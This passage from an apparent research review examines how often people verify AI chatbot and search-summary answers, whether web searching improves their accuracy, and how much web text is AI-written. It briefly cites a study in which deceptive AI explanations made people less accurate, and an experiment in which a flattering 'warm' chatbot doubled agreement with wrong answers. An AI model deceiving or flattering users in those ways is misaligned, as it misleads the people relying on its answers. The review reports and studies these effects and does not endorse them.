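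Later surveys give a similar range. The institute's 2026 survey found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In a British study by the polling firm Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reported that figure on behalf of a publishers' association, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI reduces its members' traffic.

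In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They told the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, without mentioning references, and recorded when a student hovered the mouse over a reference or clicked on it. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

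Twelve students are far too few to rank the nine systems, which date from July 2025 anyway. But these students were told to judge accuracy, and most of the time they still did not open the sources. They may have known some of the answers already, and nothing bad would have happened if they were wrong. They might well check more before taking a drug.

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, uses much larger records from ordinary life. For the study, 900 US adults let an app track their browsing throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. The researchers worked out what each person did next from the address of the next page they visited. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link in the summary itself in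 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These records have some gaps. The researchers did not have the pages people saw, so they ran the same searches again in April, by which time Google may have added, dropped or changed some summaries. They looked only for the first three links in each summary, so they could have mistaken a click on a fourth for a visit to an unrelated site.

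A more serious problem is that Google does not show AI summaries at random. In Pew's data, a summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words but 53% of searches of ten words or more, and summaries were also more common when people typed a question. People who type a full question may want a quick answer and not intend to click on anything. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a regression, which separates the influence of several factors. They accounted for query length and form, and for each person's general tendency to click.

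The difference remained. For the simplest queries, the odds of clicking on a result were about half as high when an AI Overview was present, and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. The drop in clicking was somewhat smaller for longer queries. Chapekis and colleagues also work at Pew and used the same panel and month, so their result supports Pew's reading of the data but isn't an independent finding. They make no causal claim either.

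In their model, a person one standard deviation more inclined to click than the average panel member had about five times the average odds of clicking, a much bigger difference than the one associated with the overview. So Pew's 8% is an average over some people who open results fairly often and many who hardly ever do.

Only an experiment can show whether the overviews themselves cause the drop. Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran one for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over two weeks in January and February 2026, these two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of them triggered an overview (or would have,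 if the extension had not removed it).

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview: clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that trigger an overview: share with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no such click | 50% | 47% |

These clicks exclude adverts. The overviews reduced them by 38%, and Agarwal and Sen estimated the drop at 39.8% in a later analysis. The bottom two rows test the method, because they cover pages where the extension changed nothing. The two groups behaved almost identically on those pages. More than 95% of participants either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers. The effect came almost entirely from overviews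 at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them.

A third group of 295 people got Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search, for every query. They visited outside websites less often than the group with ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because so many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode.

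The experiment and Pew's records show an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same size, but they differ on how often people click. In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview on the page led to at least one outside click, about three times the rate in Pew's data. This may be partly because Agarwal and Sen recorded every click, on desktop computers only, while Pew's researchers counted only the next page and had to match it to results they collected weeks later. The 1% figure should therefore be treated as approximate. But clicks on cited sources were scarce in the experiment too, with links inside the overviews drawing only about 8% of all clicks.

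In an ordinary search, people open a page to get the answer, and they can see there who wrote it and when. Agarwal and Sen's participants could get the answer from the overview without opening a page, so looking at the source became an extra step, which they often skipped. The experiment can't show how many would have looked at the author or the date if they had opened the page.

### Why the surveys and the records disagree

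Most surveys count people, while browsing records count searches or visits. If 100 people each read 20 AI answers a week and 75 of them check one answer each, a survey would correctly show that 75% of people check at least sometimes. But they would have checked only 75 of 2,000 answers, or just under 4%.

People also check in ways that click records don't capture. The driver with the parking fine can look at the back of the ticket. Kelley's respondents mentioned searching the web, asking experts and comparing several AI tools. If someone doubts a ChatGPT answer and looks it up on Google, Pew's researchers would see an ordinary Google search. If that person then reads the AI Overview and stops, the researchers would see a search with no click, even though the person was checking an answer.

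Chatbot records also miss checks made outside the conversation. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic researchers used AI to classify user behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude was producing something like a document, code or an app than when it wasn't. Perhaps people question work less when it looks finished. But Anthropic notes that users may instead run the code, test the app or show the draft to a colleague, none of which appears in the conversation.

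Many queries, such as an actor's age, are also too trivial to be worth checking. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, and one said they trust the information completely when it can be wrong, but only 70–80% when it has to be right. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they verify answers on health or politics. Pew's 1% is an average over everything people searched for, so in principle it could include careful checking of the few answers that mattered. Agarwal and Sen planned to break their results down by type of query but had not done so in the April 2026 version of their paper.

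None of this fully explains the Reuters Institute's figures, because its survey asked about the same act that Pew recorded. If the 33% who "always or often" click through did so for only half of the AI answers they see, and everyone else never did, the overall rate would still be about 16%. Pew found a rate of 1% for links in the summary, and 9% even with ordinary results included. The institute describes its data as broadly in line with Pew's, but these numbers don't seem to support that. The surveys covered other countries and a slightly later period, which may explain some of the gap, but people most likely overestimate how often they click.

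The institute itself warns that people misremember what they did and tend to give answers that make them look good. Question order may have added to this in the American survey. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking right after two questions on how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, so people may have felt careless admitting that they don't check.

### What a click rate cannot show

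People who work on search engines have long known that a search without a click may be a success, as when someone reads tomorrow's weather on the results page and leaves. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) calls this "good abandonment" and describes a measure for predicting when it has happened. In one test of a change to search rankings, clicks went up while predicted good abandonment went down, and in another test the reverse happened. So fewer clicks don't necessarily mean that people are worse off. Agarwal and Sen's participants, for example, were equally satisfied with their searches with and without the overviews.

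But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. A driver who reads in an overview that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then closes the browser, leaves the same browsing record whether the real deadline is 30 days or 21. The driver would probably also report the same satisfaction in a survey taken before any appeal failed.

People who don't click on an AI summary's sources may not have read the summary at all. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they don't, and 10% weren't sure. Someone who scrolls past the summary has no reason to check it, but their visit is still counted as one without a click on its sources.

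People also click for reasons other than checking. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46% of people who trust AI search answers said they always or often click through, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. If people clicked mainly to test the answer, one would expect the opposite. The institute suggests that many use the links to read more about the subject, but people who click may also come to trust the answers because they find that the sources agree with them. According to The Decoder, a website that covers AI, the institute's 2026 survey found that 44% of chatbot users who click through to news sources do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source.

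Even someone who opens a source to check an answer may read only the first paragraph. It takes an audit of the citations to find out whether the page supports the answer, and an experiment to find out whether people end up with more accurate beliefs.

### Who is least able to check

Looking something up takes a working internet connection. In Kenya and Nigeria, 43% of the respondents whose complaints Oyemike and colleagues could classify said that AI tools were slow to load or needed a stronger signal. These people cross-checked a little less often than the others (80.7% against 87.2%), though the difference is not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The researchers plausibly explain it by noting that checking an answer uses the same weak connection as getting it. People who pay for mobile data also pay for each page they open.

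Phones also make the sources harder to see. Chapekis and colleagues note that an AI Overview on a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more", while a desktop browser shows up to three beside the text. Age may matter too. Nearly 40% of 18- to 24-year-olds told the Reuters Institute that they often click through from AI answers, compared with 28% of people aged 55 and over. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that overviews displaced more clicks among older users. Perera and colleagues, in a study of AI use in spreadsheets cited by Kelley and colleagues, observed that checking can be different and more complicated for blind people.

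A person's first language affects what they can do when checking AI output takes too much effort. In the interviews by Viana and colleagues, 16 of the 21 native English speakers had given up AI for some tasks because of the effort, but only 6 of the 15 non-native speakers had. The numbers are small and the students did different work. One possible reason is that doing without AI is harder for someone who has to write a paper in a second language. Nine of the 15 non-native speakers defended using AI as a way to compete on equal terms with native speakers.

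Skill matters most when people rely on their own suspicion to decide when to check. One of Kelley's respondents, who otherwise looks everything up, might skip the check on a familiar subject because they know enough to judge the answer. That is reasonable, but someone who knows little about the subject can't judge the answer that way.

Most of the research leaves out the people who would find checking hardest. Oyemike and colleagues say their respondents are probably among the most advantaged AI users in the two countries. Viana's respondents were all graduate students, and Agarwal and Sen accepted only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had browsed on at least 10 of the previous 20 days. The Reuters Institute cautions that its online survey under-represents people who are not online, who tend to be older, poorer and less formally educated.

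## Experiments on whether checking makes people more accurate

To test whether checking works, researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison between people who check and people who don't. In the most detailed experiments of this kind, searching the web made people more likely to believe false news. Those experiments predate AI summaries in search results, and later ones with AI answers have had mixed results.

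### Searching the web about false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments with American participants. For most of the experiments, the researchers took the most popular article of the past day from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, and low-quality sites that leaned liberal, conservative or neither way. Participants read the articles and rated each central claim as "true", "false or misleading" or "impossible to determine".

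Fact-checking organisations rarely cover a story that quickly. The researchers therefore paid professional fact-checkers from national news outlets $10 per article to rate the same claims, and treated the most common verdict as the right answer.

People in the search condition had to find evidence from someone other than the article's author. They were told to search by keyword and use the best evidence they could find. If they found no source they trusted, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". They then reported their search terms and pasted in a link. This procedure is close to independent verification and much more demanding than the advice to "check important info".

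The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New, 2019–20 | A separate group that was not told to search | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | New, 2019–20 | The same people before searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Those from experiment 2, months later | The same people before searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
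| 4 | New, about COVID-19, 2020 | The same people before searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | New, 2021, with Google results recorded | A separate group that was not told to search | +10.7 | +15 |

Aslett and colleagues also describe the first result as a 19% increase, which is a relative figure. About 30% of the people who weren't told to search rated a false article as true, and the instruction to search raised that to about 36%. The difference is 5.7 percentage points, or 19% of the starting figure. In the next three experiments, the relative increase was between 18% and 22%.

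In Experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false or misleading". In the terms of the checking condition, people caught about 6% of their errors by searching. The condition leaves out the harm done when searching led people to give up correct doubts.

Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that thought again without searching, so some of the people who switched might have done so anyway. Experiments 1 and 5 used separate comparison groups, and their results were in the same direction.

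### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues favour an explanation based on data voids, which are search topics with so few reliable pages that poor ones fill the results. They take the idea from a 2019 report by Golebiewski and boyd. False news tends to create such voids because low-quality sites reuse one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases that reliable outlets don't use. Mainstream journalists also often ignore the story, and fact-checkers never get to most false claims, or publish days or weeks later. Someone who searches may therefore find several pages that agree because they all copied the same original, and this circular confirmation looks like independent support.

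In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that each searcher saw. The researchers judged the sites by their scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 and treat anything below 60 as unreliable. When people searched about a false article, 38% of them saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

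People whose search results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. Those who saw only highly rated sites were about as likely to believe it as non-searchers. This is also discouraging, because even good search results brought no measurable benefit. Aslett and colleagues caution that neither comparison proves cause and effect, because the results people saw depended partly on their search terms.

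About 9% of participants' searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. When the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search by headline or web address.

One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered". Someone who pastes a chatbot's sentence into Google could also get unreliable results if the wording is unusual, and the risk may grow as AI writes more of the web. But Aslett and colleagues tested only news articles.

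### How far the result goes

The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the false articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they report for this test. It also seemed weaker for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Some of the people counted as wrong for believing a disputed article may have been at least partly right.

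Dropouts are a problem in experiment 5, which found the largest effect. In the search group, 62% of those who entered the survey left before the end, compared with 20% in the other group. The search group's extension worked only if people waited at least five seconds on each results page. The remaining participants had similar demographics in both groups, but those in the search group may have been more patient or needed the money more.

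Searching also raised belief in true articles, so its effect on overall accuracy depends on how many of the articles people check are true. If people checked 1,000 articles, 900 of them true, and the effects from experiment 1 applied, they would accept about 65 more true articles and about 6 more false ones. If only 500 were true, they would accept about 36 more true articles and 29 more false ones. People who check everything are probably closer to the first case, while those who check only what looks suspicious may be closer to the second, even though checking selectively is a more sensible use of limited time.

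Among true stories, searching helped mostly with those from low-quality sites, raising correct ratings by 8 to 23 percentage points. The three before-and-after experiments found no significant change for true stories from mainstream outlets. Between 65% and 80% of non-searchers had already rated those stories correctly, which left less room for improvement.

The experiments ran from 2019 to 2021, so the participants saw search pages without AI summaries. They also judged popular articles that the researchers had picked, many about contested politics, whereas many AI answers concern more routine matters. A patient who looks up a rumoured cure might be searching in a data void, but the driver who looks up an appeal deadline isn't, because the city publishes the rule.

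### Teaching people to search better

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, used the search records from experiment 5 to argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. They analysed 765 queries about false articles. People who rejected the article after searching had made more queries than those who didn't (an average of 1.82 against 1.53), borrowed fewer words from the headline and seen slightly more reliable sites (an average NewsGuard score of 87 against 83).

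These differences are small, and they may not be the reason some people did better. Someone who already doubts a story may choose different search terms from someone who believes it. The analysis also covers only people who searched, so it cannot show that good searchers did better than people who never searched.

In their own study, Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to steer people towards better queries through the design of the search page, with limited success. Reading the whole list of results did appear to help. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, likewise conclude that broader searches make people more willing to revise their beliefs.

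Media literacy courses teach a more specific technique called lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about its source. Professional fact-checkers commonly do this. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that courses such as Civic Online Reasoning teach much more than "search online", so their results are not evidence against such courses. They cite a 2021 study by Breakstone and colleagues in which college students learned lateral reading in an online course, and they call for further testing. It is also easier to do well in a course than to keep using the technique months later, when nobody is grading it.

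In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tried teaching lateral reading at the moment people needed it. They asked 261 people a yes-or-no question about a medical treatment, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and took the right answers from Cochrane's reviews of medical research. One group had ordinary search links. Another also had an AI summary, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The last group had the same kind of summary plus a chatbot coach that asked how they would judge a source and refused to answer the medical question.

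| | Links only | Links and wrong AI summary | Links, wrong AI summary and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary lowered accuracy by almost 23 percentage points, yet people were about as confident as before. The coach did not significantly improve accuracy. Bink and colleagues write that the coached group matched the group with links only, but the coached group's 52% accuracy is well below the other group's 66%, and a study this small can easily miss a real difference.

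The coaching seems to have left people less time to look at sources. They talked to the coach for about three minutes on average, in a study meant to last seven, and nearly all did so before they searched. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Across all three groups, people who opened a search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, although this may be because careful people open more results. The researchers tested everyone straight after a single session, so the trial cannot show whether the coaching would have helped later.

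Search result previews saying a treatment worked were about twice as common as previews saying it didn't, and 56% of first clicks went to results that plainly said "yes", while only 2% went to results that plainly said "no". People were right 89% of the time about melatonin, which does help with jet lag, but only 33% of the time about traction, which doesn't help back pain. If people find and prefer pages that support a claim, that could also help explain why Aslett's participants became more likely to believe both true and false stories.

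### Sources and explanations in AI answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found signs that links in an AI answer can prompt people to check it, but can also make it look more credible. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

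People were more confident in their final answers when they saw an explanation, sources or both. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so their judgment improved along with their confidence. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

The result is encouraging for AI products that cite their sources, as long as the citations are relevant and accurate. It also suggests that a well-written explanation is a poor substitute for a source. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which people were 14 percentage points less accurate at judging news headlines after reading deceptive AI explanations than with no feedback.

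### Warm chatbots and the decision to verify

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people check a chatbot's answers however they liked. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". A browser extension recorded which other pages and AI tools people visited.

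Whether people checked depended mainly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their doubts therefore did not help them find the errors, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save time by checking only doubtful answers.

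The chatbot's warm style roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer. The experiment found no significant change in how often people checked or were right. Both findings can be true because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

People who used other AI tools more were more accurate overall, but visits to ordinary web pages made no measurable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that verifying with another AI tool could be an alternative to web search, but the evidence is thin. The same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so people who use these tools more may just be more accurate anyway. When the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, using other AI tools was linked to higher accuracy only for the right ones.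 A second AI tool may therefore be good at confirming a correct answer but much less useful for catching an error.

The questions also put web pages at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because sources conflict. One was which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The study's answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. A person can check a question like this carefully and still get the wrong answer.

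### Labels that say how far to trust an answer

Kelley's survey respondents wanted to know which AI answers were likely to be wrong, and a confidence label might help them judge. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several designs in June 2025 by showing 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label or percentage, icons for its sources, sources plus cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra.

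The designs made small differences to how much people trusted the chatbot, but these differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants could not look anything up, and the experiment did not test whether they ended up knowing the correct answer. It measured trust and impressions instead, so it cannot show whether labels improve accuracy.

The study does show how hard it is to spot an error by reading. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63. One of the incorrect answers put the starting dose of a blood pressure drug at 500 mg, five times the correct amount. A high-confidence label raised an answer's rating by about as much as being correct did.

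The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels didn't indicate which answers were right. A system whose confidence matched its accuracy might help people more. Even those labels could backfire if people misunderstood them. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

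### When checking helped, failed or did harm

Some experiments have found that searching makes people more accurate. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK, in which web searches and conversations with AI increased political knowledge and reduced belief in misinformation equally well. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who had watched misleading videos rated them less credible after searching the internet, and the average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

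It is unclear why these results differ from those of Aslett and colleagues. Better coverage is a likely reason, since journalists and fact-checkers write a lot about elections and well-known COVID rumours. But Aslett's participants also did worse with COVID articles, and with articles several months old. The format may matter too. A reader can copy an article's wording into a search box, whereas someone who has watched a video has to put the claim into their own words, which may lead them to better pages.

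Checking AI answers helped most clearly when they came with useful sources, as in Kim's experiment. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with medical questions in which web searches made people more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with an AI system. But people who had the AI system were still less accurate overall than people without it.

Checking failed when people spent their effort on something other than good sources, as Bink's participants did with the coach, or when the sources conflicted. It did harm when people searched using the wording of a false claim and found pages that repeated it. The driver with the parking fine can reduce that risk by looking up the city's appeal rules instead of searching for the chatbot's sentence about 30 days.

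## Measurements of AI-written text in the sources people check against

People who check an AI answer by searching the web may be comparing it with more AI-written text. Recent estimates of how much of the web was written or edited by AI range from 10% to about half, mainly because researchers count different sets of pages. For someone checking a claim, it matters more whether the pages they find drew it from separate sources, which none of these estimates measures.

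### Pew's estimate and the detector's mistakes

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pew Research Center, sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The sample included 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran the pages through Open Pangram, a model that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the page.

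In July 2026, 10% of pages met that standard. The sample included many pages too old for a chatbot to have written. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

In samples from 2026, the model flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages.

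Some of these flags are mistakes. In early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, the same model flagged 1.1% of .com pages, 0.6% of .edu pages and 0.4% of .gov pages, and nearly all of those must have been false alarms. The rise on .com is far too large for false alarms at that rate to explain. On .edu and .gov, however, the 2026 figures are barely above the 2021 ones, and the .gov figure is only about five pages out of 669. Pew's data therefore show that AI text is rare on .edu and .gov sites, but not whether it is increasing there.

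Detectors also miss AI text. If a detector flags a share F of all pages, wrongly flags a share f of human-written ones and catches a share s of AI-written ones, then

**true share of AI pages = (F − f) / (s − f)**

Pew's 10% is the share flagged, uncorrected for detector errors. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written text, the true share is 9.1% if it catches all AI-written text, 12.7% if it catches 72%, and 18.4% if it catches half.

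In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They treated detector flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms and used texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss. They estimate the AI-written share for August 2026 at 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages.

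The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both teams used Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and corrected for missed AI text. They probably also used a looser cutoff, since the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% of Pew's. A looser cutoff flags more AI text but also more human text.

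Their correction also has weaknesses. The texts of known origin came mostly from older AI models. The team used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but estimated that it did little better than chance on ordinary web pages. The result therefore depends almost entirely on one detector, and the stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% seems too narrow.

In both studies, official and academic sites had much less AI text than commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Their model estimated nearly 2% for .gov in December 2021, so the increase since then is about 4 percentage points. AI text was also less common on the sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive (11.6%), than on the least connected sites (27.5%), many of which belong to small businesses and local organisations.

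### Why the other figures are higher

Studies of new pages give higher figures than studies of the whole web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The team, from Stanford University, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, sampled pages by the month in which the Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They excluded pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and ran the longest paragraph of each remaining page through a commercial Pangram detector.

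Pew describes the figure from Dolezal and colleagues as broadly in line with its own 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two figures cover different periods. Pew's covers everything in the July 2026 snapshot dated since late 2022, including pages from early 2023, when little new writing came from AI. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers pages that were new in mid-2025.

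*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, gives the highest figure: about 50% of new articles are mainly AI-generated. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English pages dated between January 2020 and March 2026 and kept only articles and listicles of at least 100 words. Graphite defines AI writing more strictly than Pew does, but its sample leaves out the shop pages, contact pages and old forum threads that make up much of the web.

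| Study | Pages counted | Period of the estimate | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% flagged |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% flagged |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 32.8% |
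| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a long paragraph | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50%, mainly AI |

The trends in the studies also differ, but they can both be right. Graphite's share has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. If AI steadily writes half of all new articles, its share of the whole web still rises as new pages join the old ones, and AI may also be spreading to pages that aren't articles.

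### What turns up in a search

People who look something up see the pages that a search engine ranks highly, so a random sample of the web may be a poor guide to what they read. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing between February and August 2025, using titles from the advice site wikiHow. They looked for sites where AI had written most of the informational text, judging each site by 15 of its pages. In tests, this method mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites.

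At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches. The true figure is probably higher, because fewer than a third of the sites in the results had enough usable pages to judge. It may also have risen since. The detection method, which uses Binoculars, missed every test site the researchers built with some of 2026's leading models, so repeating the study today would require a better detector.

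Sites dominated by AI text ranked almost as high on Bing as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

The usual signs of a trustworthy site were also unreliable. About two thirds of the AI-dominated sites in the results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023, so an old web address is little reassurance. CGS.org once belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Among sites from Common Crawl and Bing, He and Govindan also found 18, with more than 290,000 posts in total, that sent their advertising income to the same account. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait, so someone who found the same tip on three of them would have seen three different bylines from the same publisher.

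### The arithmetic of agreement

How much circular confirmation weakens a check depends on how the pages came to share an origin, as the parking example can show.

Suppose the driver thinks the chatbot's 30-day deadline is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. The driver then finds the same deadline on three motoring sites. Each site is four times as likely to give that deadline if it is right than if it is wrong. If the sites are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, which brings them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1.

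If one author looked up the rule and the other two copied that author's article, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1. If all three took the deadline from the chatbot, they would have written "30 days" whether or not it was true, so the odds are still 1 to 1.

| Where the three sites got the deadline | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each author looked it up | 64 to 1 | 98% |
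| One looked it up and two copied | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All three repeated the chatbot | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The driver usually can't tell which of the three cases applies, because they all look the same. Even a small chance of copying makes the sites' agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose an author who looks up the rule writes "30 days" 80% of the time if that is correct and 20% of the time if it isn't. A one-in-ten chance that two of the sites copied the third lowers the odds that "30 days" is correct from 64 to 1 to about 20 to 1. An even chance of copying lowers them to about 6 to 1.

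A site that gives a different deadline may therefore be more useful than a fourth that agrees, because its author probably didn't rely on the same answer. A single good source can also outweigh all three sites. If the city's own page is 99 times as likely to state a true deadline as a false one, it alone moves the odds from even to 99 to 1.

Copying is much older than AI, and it is how the false news stories in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues spread through data voids. AI makes copying easier and can also hide it. Two writers who ask the same chatbot may get the same wrong deadline in different words, so searching for a repeated phrase won't reveal the common origin.

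### Simulations of search results filling with AI text

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens to search results as AI pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to find ten real web pages for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 more articles per question, each based on a random selection of the real pages. They told it to write like a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank highly.

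The researchers added the articles one at a time. After each addition, they recorded which pages reached the top ten and whether an AI system that read those pages answered the question correctly. They ran the experiment twice, once with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by keywords, and once with an AI model that ranked them.

| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten (keywords / AI ranking) | Correct answers (keywords / AI ranking) |
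|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

The AI articles dominated the results, but the answers did not get worse. An AI judge found the correct answer in 66.8% of them, compared with 51.7% of the real pages. This is probably because the model wrote each article to answer the question, while a real page may cover the subject without answering it.

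The articles gave someone checking a claim no new evidence. Each was a mixture of the same ten real pages, so agreement among eight articles might reflect only one or two of those pages. The accuracy figures don't capture this because they measure only whether the answer was right.

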